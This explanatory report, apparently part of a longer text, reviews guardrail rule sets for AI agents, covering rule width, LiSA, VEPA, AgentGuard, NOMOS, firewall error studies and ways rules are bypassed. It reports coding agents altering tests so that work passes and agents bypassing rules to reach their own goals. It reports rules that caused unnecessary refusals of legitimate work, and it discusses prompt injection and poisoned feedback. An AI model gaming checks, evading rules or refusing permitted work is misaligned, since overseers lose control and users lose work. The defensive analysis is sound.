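If a leak does 1,000 times as much harm as a blocked email, the wider rule is better when more than about one in 1,000 of the additional calls it blocks is harmful. Blocking exports to all outsiders would have stopped nine more emails in the company's log, seven to the auditor and two that nobody could explain. If those two were leaks, q, the harmful share, is 22%, far above the threshold. Blocking all 3,000 outside emails a month would be justified only if about three or more of them were leaks. The company may not know H and L well,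 but it often needs only their rough ratio.

A very wide rule can block much legitimate work along with attacks. Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a policy engine whose rules are programs in Lean, a language that can also check mathematical proofs. They tested it on DTap, a platform that attacks agents in settings such as travel, finance and medicine. The wide rule let agents read the customer's own records and public data but not change anything. The success rate of attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9% when the user's own request was malicious, and from 22.3% to 3.8% when the attack was planted in material that the agent read. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

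In the telecom setting, where legitimate tasks rarely needed to change anything, task success stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. The same policy made the agent almost useless in other settings. Sankar and colleagues therefore treat the very low attack rates in those settings as an upper limit on protection, since a policy that allowed legitimate changes would also give attackers more opportunities.

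A company can find some rules that are too wide before they block anyone, by comparing each rule with the purpose of the system. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a rule for an assistive robot that depended on a person's assent, which an unresponsive person can't give. An analysis method called LEGOS identified the rule as too restrictive for the robot's purpose. A month of logs might not have revealed this, because it may not have included an emergency with an unresponsive person.

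### Waiting for evidence before widening a rule

A company can wait for more cases after an incident before deciding how wide a new rule should be. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that drafts broad lessons soon after mistakes occur but doesn't use them until enough cases support them. The guardrail is a language model that decides whether to allow or refuse an action. At the end of each day, a stronger model turns reports of the guardrail's mistakes into at most three general statements, each with a recommended decision. One example is that people in confidential roles may still share public information. When a similar case comes up, LiSA adds the statement to the guardrail's prompt. These statements are guidance in ordinary language rather than conditions that an engine executes, but they can be too broad or too narrow in the same way.

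A broad statement works poorly when similar cases call for different decisions. In one example, a person tells others that a friend attended a public lecture. This is fine if the lecture was part of an interfaith dialogue, but not if it was a meeting of a fringe group. LiSA groups similar past cases, and when cases in the same group were decided differently, it writes a pair of local rules that identify how the cases differ.

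Kim and colleagues also derived a limit on how much a split of this kind can help. Let z be a group of similar cases and η the share of them that the guardrail should refuse. A single decision for the whole group is wrong at least min(η, 1 − η) of the time, so splitting the group can't remove more errors than

Pr(z) × min(η, 1 − η)

where Pr(z) is the group's share of all cases. In the company's log, the draft rule matched ten of 12,000 emails. If three were leaks and seven went to the auditor, η is 0.3, and splitting the group can correct at most three decisions in 12,000. If all ten had been leaks, there would have been nothing to correct. The formula counts every mistake equally, so a company that fears leaks much more than delays would have to weight them.

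The broad statements have to pass a confidence test. Suppose a statement gives the right decision in an unknown share θ of future cases, and that before any evidence every value of θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Each confirmation makes high values of θ more plausible and each contradiction makes low values more plausible. After s confirmations and c contradictions, θ follows the distribution Beta(1 + s, 1 + c). LiSA takes the 5% quantile of this distribution, a cautious estimate that leaves only a 5% probability that the true value is lower. With no contradictions the calculation is short. The probability that θ is below x is x^(s+1), and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

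x = 0.05^(1/(s+1))

| Confirmations, with no contradictions | Cautious estimate of accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.549 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.87 |
| 28 | 0.90 |

A statement that has been right once has a perfect record, but its cautious estimate is only 0.22. LiSA's default threshold is 0.55, which a statement passes after five confirmations with no contradictions. One contradiction raises the requirement to seven confirmations. A threshold of 0.90 requires 28 confirmations with no contradictions, which could take a company years to collect if the rule concerns rare incidents.

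The company can apply this test to its draft rule by counting each email the rule would block as a confirmation if it was a leak and a contradiction if it was legitimate. With three leaks and seven legitimate emails to the auditor, the cautious estimate is 0.14. An exception for the auditor removes the contradictions and raises the estimate to 0.47, still below LiSA's threshold. Even 0.47 is too generous, because the company chose the exception after looking at the same ten emails. The next month's emails would be a fairer test. Until then, the company could hold matching emails for approval, which would prevent leaks while collecting the missing evidence.

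Kim and colleagues prove that a statement that passes the default threshold has an expected error rate of at most (1 − 0.55) + 0.05, or 50%, which is a weak guarantee. Five confirmations without a contradiction correspond to an expected error rate of about 14%, but only if they are independent tests. LiSA starts each statement's count with the reports from which the model wrote it, which are not independent tests. All of a day's reports form one group, so if six of them call for the same decision, a new statement that recommends it can pass on its first day, before it has been tested on a new case.

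### How LiSA coped with wrong reports

Kim and colleagues tested LiSA on two privacy benchmarks and on AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful requests to agents. On each simulated day, the guardrail judged 50 or 60 cases and then received reports of which decisions had been wrong. After five or ten days, the team scored it on cases it had not learned from. They used macro-F1, which accounts for missed and false alarms on both possible decisions and has a maximum of 1. In the following comparison, the guardrail was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and the team randomly reversed the correct answer in some reports.

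| Method | What it reuses | Correct reports | 10% reversed | 20% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | nothing | 0.818 | 0.818 | 0.818 |
| AGrail | a checklist | 0.857 | 0.846 | 0.832 |
| Synapse | individual past cases | 0.891 | 0.878 | 0.863 |
| ReasoningBank | broad lessons | 0.936 | 0.882 | 0.857 |
| LiSA | broad lessons with a confidence test, and local rules | 0.962 | 0.933 | 0.917 |

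When reports were correct, broad lessons worked better than individual examples because one report could improve many later decisions. But individual examples worked better when a fifth of the reports were wrong, because a mistaken example affected only the cases closest to it, while a mistaken lesson spread to many. A wider incident rule likewise does more damage if the investigation got the cause wrong.

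LiSA's two additions, local rules and a confidence test, helped in different conditions. With correct reports, removing the local rules lowered the score from 0.962 to 0.931, while removing the confidence test lowered it only to 0.959. With 20% of reports reversed, the score without the confidence test was 0.854, no better than ReasoningBank's. A test based on the simple share of correct decisions reached only 0.883, because it gives the same weight to one success out of one as to a hundred out of a hundred. When the small guardrail model wrote its own lessons, the score with correct reports fell to 0.915.

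These experiments make learning easier than it would be in a company. The guardrail received feedback on every mistake, while real users report only some. The wrong reports were also random and tended to contradict one another. But if many employees share the same misunderstanding, five of them can give a bad lesson enough support to pass. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in real use may be correlated or systematically wrong. LiSA can also set different thresholds for lessons that allow and lessons that refuse, which would suit a company more worried about leaks than delays, but the paper doesn't show how well this works.

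### Fifteen rules from 461 failures

LiSA learns where a broad lesson fails from cases that contradict it. Dai and Wang (2027), in *AGENTGUARD*, had a collection made up entirely of failures by coding agents, so it contained no examples of legitimate actions that a rule should leave alone. They dealt with this by giving each rule a safe alternative and, where a task could permit the same action, an explicit exception. A simplified example concerns an agent that has to fix a bug but changes the test that revealed it:

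- When: the task requires a fix to the source code and a test exposes the bug.
- Do not: change the test so that it passes.
- Unless: the task explicitly asks for a correction to the test.
- Instead: fix the code and run the test again.

A final field gives the stage of the work at which the rule applies. AgentGuard removes project and file names only if doing so doesn't change when the rule applies. It merges a specific rule into a general one only if the general one covers the same cases without restricting any additional legitimate behaviour. This process reduced 461 recorded failures to 15 rules. The agent loads only the rules for the kind of work it is about to do.

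Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 other tasks, using Claude Code with the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. Each task combined ordinary work with one planted problem, such as an unsafe request, a missing file or an ambiguous instruction. The agent attempted each task three times with the rules and three times without.

| Share of 300 runs | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
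| Handled the planted problem correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| Completed all the legitimate work that was possible | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Refused or abandoned legitimate work unnecessarily | 0% | 19.3% |
| Succeeded in every respect | 21.7% | 35.0% |

The agent improved overall, but it also refused more work that it should have done. The fall in completed legitimate work, from 49.0% to 42.0%, could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 17 points to a gain of 3), but the rise in unnecessary refusals is too large to be chance. But most of the safety gains didn't depend on refusing ordinary work. Three reviewers judged that the rules had prevented abnormal behaviour in 129 runs, and in 100 of these no legitimate work was lost. In 26 other runs, legitimate work was lost with no gain in safety. The rules added less than 5% to the average cost and time of a run.

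Every test task contained a trap, so the experiment doesn't measure how often the agent would refuse ordinary tasks without traps. That rate matters more to a company whose agents seldom meet traps, because the rules would help less but might still cause some refusals. All the runs used the same software project, Click, a Python library for building command-line programs. The reviewers could tell which runs had the rules because the instructions appeared in the record.

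AgentGuard's rules are instructions to the agent and do not block any actions. The agent still acted abnormally in 80 runs with the rules in place. A policy engine could enforce part of the rule about tests by denying edits to test files, but it would need a reliable record of whether the user had asked for such an edit. Another of the 15 rules requires the agent to derive every field of a structured report from evidence, and a condition on a tool call's arguments cannot test whether it has done so.

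### What happens after a denial

The loss from blocking a legitimate call, L in the earlier formula, depends on what the agent does next. It may find an acceptable way to finish the task, repeat the same call, or give up. Sankar and colleagues measured this on the customer-service tasks of τ²-bench, with five Qwen models from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters. LEANGUARD sent the agent either a notice that its call had not gone through, or a notice that also named the violated rule and gave a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

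| | No guardrail | Bare denial | Denial with rule and hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked calls | – | 983 | 719 |
| Different actions denied | – | 620 | 526 |
| Denied actions later carried out properly | – | 34 | 48 |
| Task success | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

When an action was denied without an explanation, agents often tried it again. The 2-billion-parameter model made 271 blocked calls for 141 different actions, about 1.9 attempts each, and explanations reduced this to 1.4. With explanations, agents also met the missing requirement and then completed the action for 9.1% of the denied actions, up from 5.5%. The share is low partly because many of the denied actions had no acceptable version.

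The effect on task success is less certain. Bare denials reduced success by 3.8 points, more than chance would readily explain. Denials with explanations reduced it by 1.8 points, which could be chance, as could the difference between the two kinds of denial. Four models did better with explanations than with bare denials. The largest model did worse, solving 43 tasks only with bare denials. But in 35 of those tasks, the run with explanations had no denials, so the explanations can't have caused the failures. Random differences between runs may also account for some of the other four models' gains.

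Even so, the figures allow a rough estimate of how many completed tasks are lost to the rules. Each arm of the experiment had 1,390 runs. Without a guardrail, agents carried out at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of those runs. Denying such calls without an explanation prevented them, but agents completed about 53 fewer tasks, so it is worthwhile if one forbidden change is at least 1.6 times as bad as one failed task. With explanations, agents completed about 25 fewer tasks, and the ratio drops to about 0.8. If explanations really do halve the harm from a mistaken block, a company can justify a wider rule.

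Some of that loss came from rules that were wider than the policy they were meant to enforce. Two of LEANGUARD's 45 rules for these tasks were stricter than the benchmark's written policy, and 164 of the 1,702 calls it stopped were blocked only by those two.

A useful hint tells the agent what would make the action acceptable. For the customer export, it might say that the recipient is not approved for this data and that the privacy team can approve new recipients. A manipulated agent gets the same hint, so the agent must not be able to meet the requirement just by claiming to. LEANGUARD takes its evidence from the company's records and a confirmation that applies once, to one exact action. In the experiments, another language model simulated the confirmation screen and sometimes produced incorrect confirmations.

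LEANGUARD can also search for a version of a denied call that the rules allow. Sankar and colleagues replayed 252 denials caused by the values in a call. For 88 of them, the software found such a version and proved that the rules allowed it, usually within a few milliseconds. In 64 of those cases, the change was to send a refund to the original payment method. Agents never received these corrections during the experiment, so the effect on agents' success is unknown.

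The proof shows only that the rules allow the new call. Replacing the outside address with an internal one would satisfy the company's rule on exports, but it would send the customer table to a colleague who hadn't asked for it. So developers must also specify which changes preserve what the user wanted.

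## Conflicts and regressions as rules accumulate

Before the leak, the company's finance team wrote the rule "allow the outside auditor". After the leak, the privacy team added "refuse confidential data to outsiders". Each rule works when tested alone, but a confidential file addressed to the auditor matches both, and they give opposite decisions.

Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *VEPA*, define such a conflict as two rules, r and s, with opposite decisions and at least one action in common:

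decision(r) ≠ decision(s) and scope(r) ∩ scope(s) ≠ ∅

An action in the overlap, here the file for the auditor, is a witness to the conflict.

Because a forbid rule overrides a permit rule in Cedar, the engine blocks the file. The finance team can't fix this by writing a more specific permission. Someone has to split the privacy team's rule into the part about the auditor, which goes, and the part about everyone else, which stays. The conflict-free rule set is then:

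- Refuse confidential data to outsiders other than the auditor.
- Allow the outside auditor.

After the split, someone has to decide whether the auditor may see every confidential file or only the financial ones. Nobody had to decide this while the forbid rule always took precedence.

Some conflicts are deliberate, as with an emergency stop.

### Other ways that rules interfere

A regression occurs when a rule change makes a previously correct decision wrong. The auditor's case is a regression because the files went through until the privacy team added its rule. Regressions can also occur without a conflict. Suppose the company replaces "refuse exports to the address in the incident" with "refuse exports to outsiders without a contract". Both are forbid rules, so they can't conflict. But if the partner at that address has a contract, the engine now allows the original leak.

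A rule is redundant if removing it would change no decision. For example, "refuse exports to the address in the incident" is redundant beside the wider rule "refuse exports to all outsiders". Redundancy does no harm until someone edits the wider rule. The narrow rule then takes effect again, perhaps years later, and may block an email that the company now wants to send. The narrow rule may also be useful as a backup. In the contract example, keeping it would have prevented the regression.

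A rule can also have no effect on any decision. In an AWS example, one rule permits refunds under $100 to gold customers, and another forbids refunds under $500 to gold or platinum customers. Every request that meets the permit rule also meets the forbid rule, so the permission never takes effect. In an engine that applies the first matching rule, a rule placed below a broader one likewise never applies.

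Checking for these problems by hand quickly becomes impractical. A set of n rules has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 45 for ten rules and 4,950 for a hundred.

### What happened to firewalls

Rule sets for agents are too new to show what years of additions do to them. Firewalls, which check network connections against written rules, provide older evidence. Wool (2004), in *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, examined 37 corporate rule sets from 2000 and 2001, all for Check Point's FireWall-1. The smallest had 5 rules and the largest 2,671. Wool measured the complexity of each set as

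RC = rules + objects + i(i − 1)/2

Objects are the named machines and groups of machines that the rules refer to, and i is the number of network interfaces on the firewall. The last term is therefore the number of pairs of interfaces between which traffic can pass.

Wool then looked for 12 kinds of error that violate established security guidelines, such as letting any service in from outside. Nine of the 12 appeared in more than half of the firewalls. A rule set with complexity RC had about ln(RC) + 1.5 kinds of error, or roughly 6 at a complexity of 100 and 8 at 1,000. The only reasonably well-configured sets, with three errors or fewer, had a complexity under 100, but two other sets under 100 had at least six errors.

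Wool (2010), in *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, repeated the study with 84 rule sets from 2003 to 2005, covering firewalls from two manufacturers and 36 kinds of error. The second study needed a new measure of complexity because the manufacturers organise their rules differently. Errors again increased with complexity, from an expected 14 at a complexity of 1,000 to 22 at 10,000. In a mailing-list post between the two studies, Wool (2006) attributed the errors to people's inability to keep a large configuration in their heads.

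That explanation is plausible, but the studies don't rule out others. They count each kind of error once per firewall, so a large set has more chances to contain every kind even if its individual rules are no worse. The complex sets may also have been older and had more administrators over the years. All the sets came from organisations that wanted an audit, which may have made the sample worse than average. Most of the errors were overly broad permissions, so the studies provide little evidence about conflicts in particular.

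Wool recommended giving a new part of the network its own small firewall instead of adding more rules to the main one. A company could similarly keep a separate rule set for each agent, so that the rules on refunds never interact with those on customer email. But any rule meant for all agents would then exist in several copies, which someone would have to update together.

### What software can prove about a rule set

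Cedar's analysis software can test whether a permission can ever take effect by searching for a request that meets the permit rule and no forbid rule. If no such request exists, the analysis proves that the permission can never take effect for any possible request, including those not in any log. AWS runs checks of this kind on the whole rule set when a customer attaches rules to a gateway. If the checks find a logical error, the operation fails and the customer gets a description of the problem.

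The software can also compare two versions of a rule set. In AWS's example, a rule permits a bulk discount on orders of at least 50 items, unless the order includes a limited-edition product. Someone edits the exception so that it applies only to limited-edition orders of more than 200 items. Although the edit adds a condition, it loosens the rule by narrowing the exception, and an order for 73 limited-edition items now gets the discount. The analysis labels the discount tool "more permissive" and the refund tool "equivalent".

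This comparison would catch the mistake with the partner's contract, because a change meant to tighten the rules would show up as more permissive in one respect. It is less useful for the auditor's case, because any new forbid rule makes the set less permissive, and the analysis can't show which of the newly blocked emails the company wanted to send. To identify those, the company needs a list of decisions it knows are right.

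In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured how often a language model produces structurally defective rules when it writes them from a policy document. They used the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench. For each policy sentence, the model chose a condition from a fixed list and the tools the condition should apply to. Ordinary software then checked each proposed rule against the tools' parameters and two small tables. One table listed the tools that can make each condition true, and the other listed the arguments that each condition reads.

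The checks repaired or rejected 29 of 79 proposed airline rules (37%) and 7 of 53 retail rules (13%) for defects such as these:

- A retail rule blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer, including the two tools that perform authentication. No conversation could have got past the start.
- An airline rule required authentication in a setting that has no authentication tool.
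- Some conditions read an argument that the tool does not have.
- Some rules demanded the customer's confirmation before the agent could even look something up.

In a separate test with the checks switched off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function. A larger, more expensive model also proposed rules with some of these defects.

A forbid rule can look active but never fire if it reads an argument that the tool doesn't have. In tests on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks, one rule was supposed to block messages to unknown recipients, but it read an argument called `recipient`, which the chat tools don't have. Attacks succeeded in 15 of 105 trials. After an automatic repair, no attacks succeeded, but the agent's success rate on tasks without an attack fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. The earlier rate was higher partly because the rule had never fired.

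Yu and colleagues check for deadlocks one rule at a time, so they can miss two rules that pass separately but block each other. Suppose one rule requires the agent to look up an order before verifying the customer, and another requires it to verify the customer first. The agent can do neither. This isn't a conflict by the definition above, since both rules refuse calls. To find the deadlock, software has to analyse which sequences of calls remain possible under both rules.

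### Rules that work but are wrong

A rule can pass every structural check and still misstate the policy. From the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", the model produced a rule that blocked the flight-update tool for basic economy bookings. But the same tool also handles cabin changes on unchanged flights, which the airline's policy allows, so the rule wrongly refused some upgrades. A set of hand-written reference rules contained the same mistake and matched all 228 refusals that the compiled airline rules made on recorded runs, including the wrong ones.

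Another rule was too weak. A travel assistant's policy allowed a new calendar event only if the user had requested its title and participants, but the compiled rule checked only whether the user had asked for some change. In one test, the user's request for an email satisfied the rule, which let a prompt injection add an event to the calendar.

Replaying rules on old calls can expose such errors. The model turned an instruction to check that a bill is overdue before requesting payment into a ban on requesting payment while a bill is overdue, which is the only time such requests are appropriate. The rule passed every structural check, but it refused 47 of 49 payment requests when Yu and colleagues replayed it on recorded runs in which the agent had succeeded. Their method flags a rule for a given tool if it refuses at least 90% of that tool's calls in these runs. The rule with the basic economy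 error refused a smaller share, so the method did not flag it.

Sometimes the policy itself is unclear. The airline's policy requires the customer's confirmation before a change, but one "yes" might cover a whole list of changes or only the next one, and no analysis of the rules can determine which reading the airline intended. When the agent ran without any rules, 66.3% of its changes violated the policy on the stricter reading and 36.8% on the looser one. With the compiled rules, the figure was 2.6% on either reading.

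### How VEPA updates rules from feedback

NOMOS needs a written policy to start from. VEPA begins with no rules and builds a set from reports of right and wrong decisions, checking for conflicts at every update:

1. A language model turns each agent action into a typed event, a record with fields for the actor, action, data, recipient, purpose, authorisation, context and tool. Each entry takes a value from a fixed list, such as "public" or "confidential", or the value "unknown".
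2. Rules test these values and allow or refuse the action. If no active rule applies, the rule set gives no decision.
3. After each batch of events, feedback arrives on some of them. VEPA separates the failures it needs to repair from the correct decisions it should preserve.
4. A language model proposes a patch, which can add, delete, rewrite, split or merge rules.
5. A verifier, which is ordinary software, rejects any patch that produces an invalid rule or a conflict. Two rules overlap if every field has some value that satisfies both. Because the lists of values are finite, the verifier can check this exactly. If it finds a conflict, it returns a witness to help the model with its next attempt.
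6. VEPA tries up to 30 patches per update and scores each resulting rule set on repairing failures and on preserving correct decisions. It discards any set that another one equals or beats on both scores, with at least one strictly better. From the rest, it picks the set whose lower score is highest.
7. A rule takes effect only when enough evidence supports it, according to a calculation similar to LiSA's. By default, it needs 13 confirmations if nothing contradicts it, about 32 with one contradiction and about 51 with two. Later contradictions can deactivate it.

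Suppose the rule "refuse confidential data to outsiders" is active and staff report that it blocked the auditor. The model proposes adding "allow the outside auditor". The verifier rejects the patch and returns a case where the two rules conflict, a confidential file for the auditor. The model then splits the refusal rule so that it no longer covers the auditor, and the verifier accepts the result. If staff have already labelled seven emails to the auditor as legitimate, the new permission needs six more such labels before it takes effect. Until then, no rule covers those emails, and a fallback such as a language model or a person decides.

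VEPA rules out conflicts but only discourages regressions. A rule set that scores 0.9 on repairs and 0.6 on preservation ranks below one that scores 0.7 and 0.8, but the higher-ranked set may still get some previously correct decisions wrong. In a test on a mixture of three benchmarks, 3.8% of previously correct decisions became wrong with VEPA, compared with 8.5% with LiSA and 7.5% with the checklist-based AGrail. A company that can't accept certain regressions could add a check that rejects any patch that causes them.

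The evidence requirement is also weaker than it looks. If a rule only just passes, there is about an even chance that its true error rate is above 5%. As in LiSA, the examples that prompted the rule also count as evidence for it. Nguyen and colleagues suggest counting only feedback that arrives after the rule exists, though rules would then take effect later.

### What VEPA's scores mean

The team tested VEPA on recorded agent actions from ASSEBench-Safety, ASSEBench-Security and ATBench, with feedback on half the events. By the final round, active rules covered about 80%, 89% and 88% of new events, respectively. On the covered events in a mixture of all three datasets, VEPA had an F1 score of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for LiSA and 0.78 for AGrail.

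F1 combines two measures. For refusals, precision is the share of refusals that were correct, and recall is the share of harmful actions that the guardrail refused. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which is high only when both are high. VEPA's scores, like LiSA's, average the F1 for refusals and the F1 for permissions.

Together, the three benchmarks contain 1,712 actions to refuse and 1,581 to allow, a nearly even split. If the split were exactly even, a guardrail that got 14% of each kind wrong would have an F1 of 0.86. Out of 100 actions, it would let seven harmful ones through and block seven legitimate ones. An F1 of 0.80 would correspond to about 20 mistakes per 100 actions, and 0.78 to about 22.

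In real use, harmful actions are much rarer. If 12 of the company's 12,000 monthly emails are harmful, a guardrail with the same error rates would let one or two of them through and block almost 1,700 legitimate emails. The F1 score would drop to about 0.47, although the guardrail would be just as accurate on each kind of email as before. VEPA's actual error rates may differ between harmful and legitimate actions, which a single F1 score doesn't show. A company deciding whether to use such a system needs to measure both rates on its own traffic.

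The comparison also leaves out events on which VEPA had no active rule. All the systems faced the same events, but VEPA had already gathered consistent evidence on these, which may favour it. VEPA still came first in another test that included every event, with a language model deciding those on which VEPA had no active rule.

The team removed parts of VEPA one at a time. F1 fell by 0.13 without the verifier, by 0.04 with a simpler search and by 0.03 when rules took effect without enough evidence. The loss of 0.13 isn't due to conflicts alone, because removing the verifier also let the model's patches go straight into the rule set. This experiment counted every uncovered event as a mistake, so its scores aren't comparable with the 0.86.

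VEPA kept its lead over LiSA and AGrail under harder conditions:

| Test on the mixed benchmarks | VEPA | LiSA | AGrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 rounds | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 20 rounds | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 30 rounds | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Feedback on only 5% of events | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| 10% of feedback reversed at random | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| False feedback aimed at prompt-injection cases | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

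In the last test, reported in the appendix, the team corrupted 10% of the feedback labels, all of them on prompt-injection examples. VEPA beat its strongest rival, a method other than LiSA or AGrail, by only 0.02. Because the score is an average over the whole mix of events, decisions about prompt injection could have become much worse without changing it much, so the result doesn't show that VEPA protected the cases under attack. Nguyen and colleagues list stronger defences against poisoned feedback as future work.

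Two other limits come from the typed events. The verifier's guarantees apply only after a language model has written the event record. An attacker's text might cause the model to record an outside recipient as internal, and the verifier would not detect the error. The fixed lists of values also limit what VEPA can learn. If the recipient field can distinguish only "internal" from "external", no patch can separate the auditor from other outsiders until a person extends the list.

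### Keeping a rule set in order

Automatic checks can find a conflict, but somebody still has to decide which rule should give way. That is easier if each rule comes with a short record:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule | Refuse confidential data to outsiders other than the auditor |
| Owner | Privacy team |
| Reason | The agent sent the customer table to an outside address |
| Must block | The customer table, addressed to a partner |
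| Must allow | The annual accounts, addressed to the auditor |
| Expiry date | Six months after the rule takes effect |

A rule's owner settles conflicts and answers complaints about blocked work. The owner should be a team or a role, because individuals leave. Later readers can use the recorded reason for a rule to judge whether it is still needed. Yu and colleagues keep the original policy sentence with every compiled rule and also send it to an agent whose action is refused. If a rule follows an incident, its record should also include the incident's cause.

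Each rule needs test cases for actions it should block and actions it should allow. A rule that blocks all email would pass a test that contained only the leak. The company should run every rule's tests whenever any rule changes, because a regression will often affect a case that belongs to another team. If the finance team's test had been in place, the privacy team would have learned about the auditor before its rule took effect.

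A temporary permission can lapse automatically on its expiry date, since default deny then applies. A forbid rule's expiry date should trigger a review instead, and the rule should stay in force until its owner decides whether to keep it, because letting it lapse would reopen the route it closed.

Tool changes should also trigger a check. If a developer renames the email tool's `to` parameter, a rule that reads the old name may stop working even though nobody has edited the rule. NOMOS repeats most of its structural checks every time it loads a rule file, but it checks arguments only when it compiles the rules, so it could miss this fault.

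Even with good records, a rule set that only grows will keep old assumptions. Wool's firewall studies offer some evidence for rebuilding rule sets periodically. Version 4.1 of Check Point's software introduced safer default settings, which should have prevented up to five errors. In Wool's 2004 study, firewalls running that version or a later one averaged 7.2 errors, compared with 9.6 for earlier versions. Wool thought the gain was smaller than expected probably because upgraded rule sets kept their old, insecure settings, so only administrators who wrote a new set from scratch benefited. The study didn't compare rebuilt and upgraded sets directly, so this evidence is limited. In Wool's 2010 study, which counted different errors, newer software versions were no better than older ones.

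To rebuild its rule set, the company would write new rules from its current requirements, without copying the old ones. It would then run all the stored test cases, compare the old and new sets with analysis software, and replay recent calls through both. It would need to explain each difference before replacing the old set.

Rebuilding a rule set can remove errors but also leave out needed rules. When Yu and colleagues compiled the retail policy, two of its requirements never became rules, one on where refunds may go and one on exchanging an item for itself. Violations of those two requirements made up 21 of the 40 that remained. Rules added after incidents are especially easy to lose this way, because the company may never have written them into the policy it rebuilds from.

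## How rule-based guardrails are bypassed

An agent bypasses a rule set when it causes a forbidden effect through actions that no rule blocks. Customer data can get out this way even if the company rebuilds its rule set without losing anything and every rule passes its tests.

Two other failures can have the same result as a bypass. A rule may be wrong, like the one that never fired because it read an argument the tool doesn't have. Enforcement may also be off, so that the gateway forwards calls the engine has denied. The log usually shows which failure occurred. If a denied call was completed, enforcement was off. If the engine allowed a call that a rule was written to block, the rule is wrong. In a bypass, each rule did what its author expected, but the author had relied on a false assumption.

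An outside attacker can bypass a rule by steering an agent with planted text, which a defence can trace to its source. An agent can also bypass a rule to reach its own goal, as OpenAI's agents did at the package server, and then there may be no hostile text to trace. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) took 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, which covers several such causes: 275 contain planted instructions, 174 involve an agent's mistake on a reasonable request, and 233 involve a user's explicit request that is dangerous in the circumstances.

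| Assumption | How it fails | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|
| The form of a call shows its effect | Another form has the same effect | Typed tools, allowlists, judging effects |
| Acceptable steps lead to an acceptable result | Permitted steps add up to a forbidden result | Running totals, sequence rules, information-flow rules |
| Every action passes the enforcement point | Another route exists | Isolation, credentials kept away from the agent |
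| The facts given to a rule are true | The agent or an attacker supplies false ones | Trusted records, verified provenance, limits on what a model may report |
| Authority serves the purpose it was given for | Someone else directs its use | The user's own permissions, scoped credentials |
| The rules, approvals and feedback are intact | Someone changes them | Rule files the agent cannot write, separate approval records, limits on learning |

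### The same effect in another form

A rule that blocks a command by matching its text works only if the rule's author thought of every other command with the same effect. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) found that 69.0–98.6% of 1,709 real command denylists failed to fully block the operations they targeted.

Replacing the shell with typed tools makes the problem smaller. The company could give its agent a tool that sends one customer's record, with the customer and the recipient as separate parameters, and no general way to run commands. This works only if the tool does no more than its call indicates. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) writes the condition as

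Eff(S, a) ⊆ Req(a)

Here Req(a) is the set of protected effects that the monitor has verified action a requests, and Eff(S, a) is the set that a actually produces when the system is in state S. A tool update can break this condition even if the rule stays the same. *ETAS* (2026), which presents a programming language for agents, cites a user who asked a coding tool to show its proposed changes and found that it had also modified the files.

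If the agent needs a shell, an allowlist at least blocks commands nobody thought of, but a permitted command may run other code. Wu and colleagues give the example of a standard build command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, because each project defines the clean-up step differently.

Their system, Caper, therefore judges a command by its effects. Like Tether, it runs the command in an isolated copy and records what happens. Tether then applies fixed rules, whereas Caper gives a language model a short report listing changed files, attempted connections and any passwords or keys the command accessed. The model decides whether these effects fit the user's task. If they don't, Caper restores the earlier state and gives the agent the reason.

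The team tested this on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. Without any approval step, 71.6% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm.

| What the approving model received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
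| The same, with effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Predicting the effects prevented at least as much harm as observing them, but the approver still blocked most of the safe twins. It could tell them from the harmful ones only when it observed the effects. The team built these tasks so that the text wouldn't reveal the difference, which favours Caper. On SABER, where the team didn't design the tasks, harmful outcomes fell from 19.7% without approval to 6.7% with it, while the best of six other systems reached 14.8%. The agent also finished fewer tasks safely, 48.6% instead of 57.4%, because it declined or paused more often.

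When a weaker model approved the commands, a third of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, even though the model received the observed effects. Caper also can't undo effects outside its container, so it has to disable the network during the trial run. It observes each command once, and may miss harm that appears only later or that several commands produce together. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper.

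### Permitted steps that add up

Two refunds of 150 each satisfy a rule that limits every refund to less than 200. If the company wants the limit to apply to a whole order, the engine needs a running total. Let T be the amount already refunded on the order and a the new amount. The engine allows the refund only if

T + a < 200

and then adds a to T. It has to check and update the total in one operation, since otherwise two simultaneous refunds could both pass against the old total. The total also has to belong to the order and not to the agent's session, or each new session would start from zero.

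*TraceGrant* (2026) applies the same idea to whole tasks. It connects each proposed effect to an unfinished part of the task, to evidence for the arguments that matter, and to a remaining budget. For example, an agent asked to pay one bill is no longer authorized to make payments after paying it.

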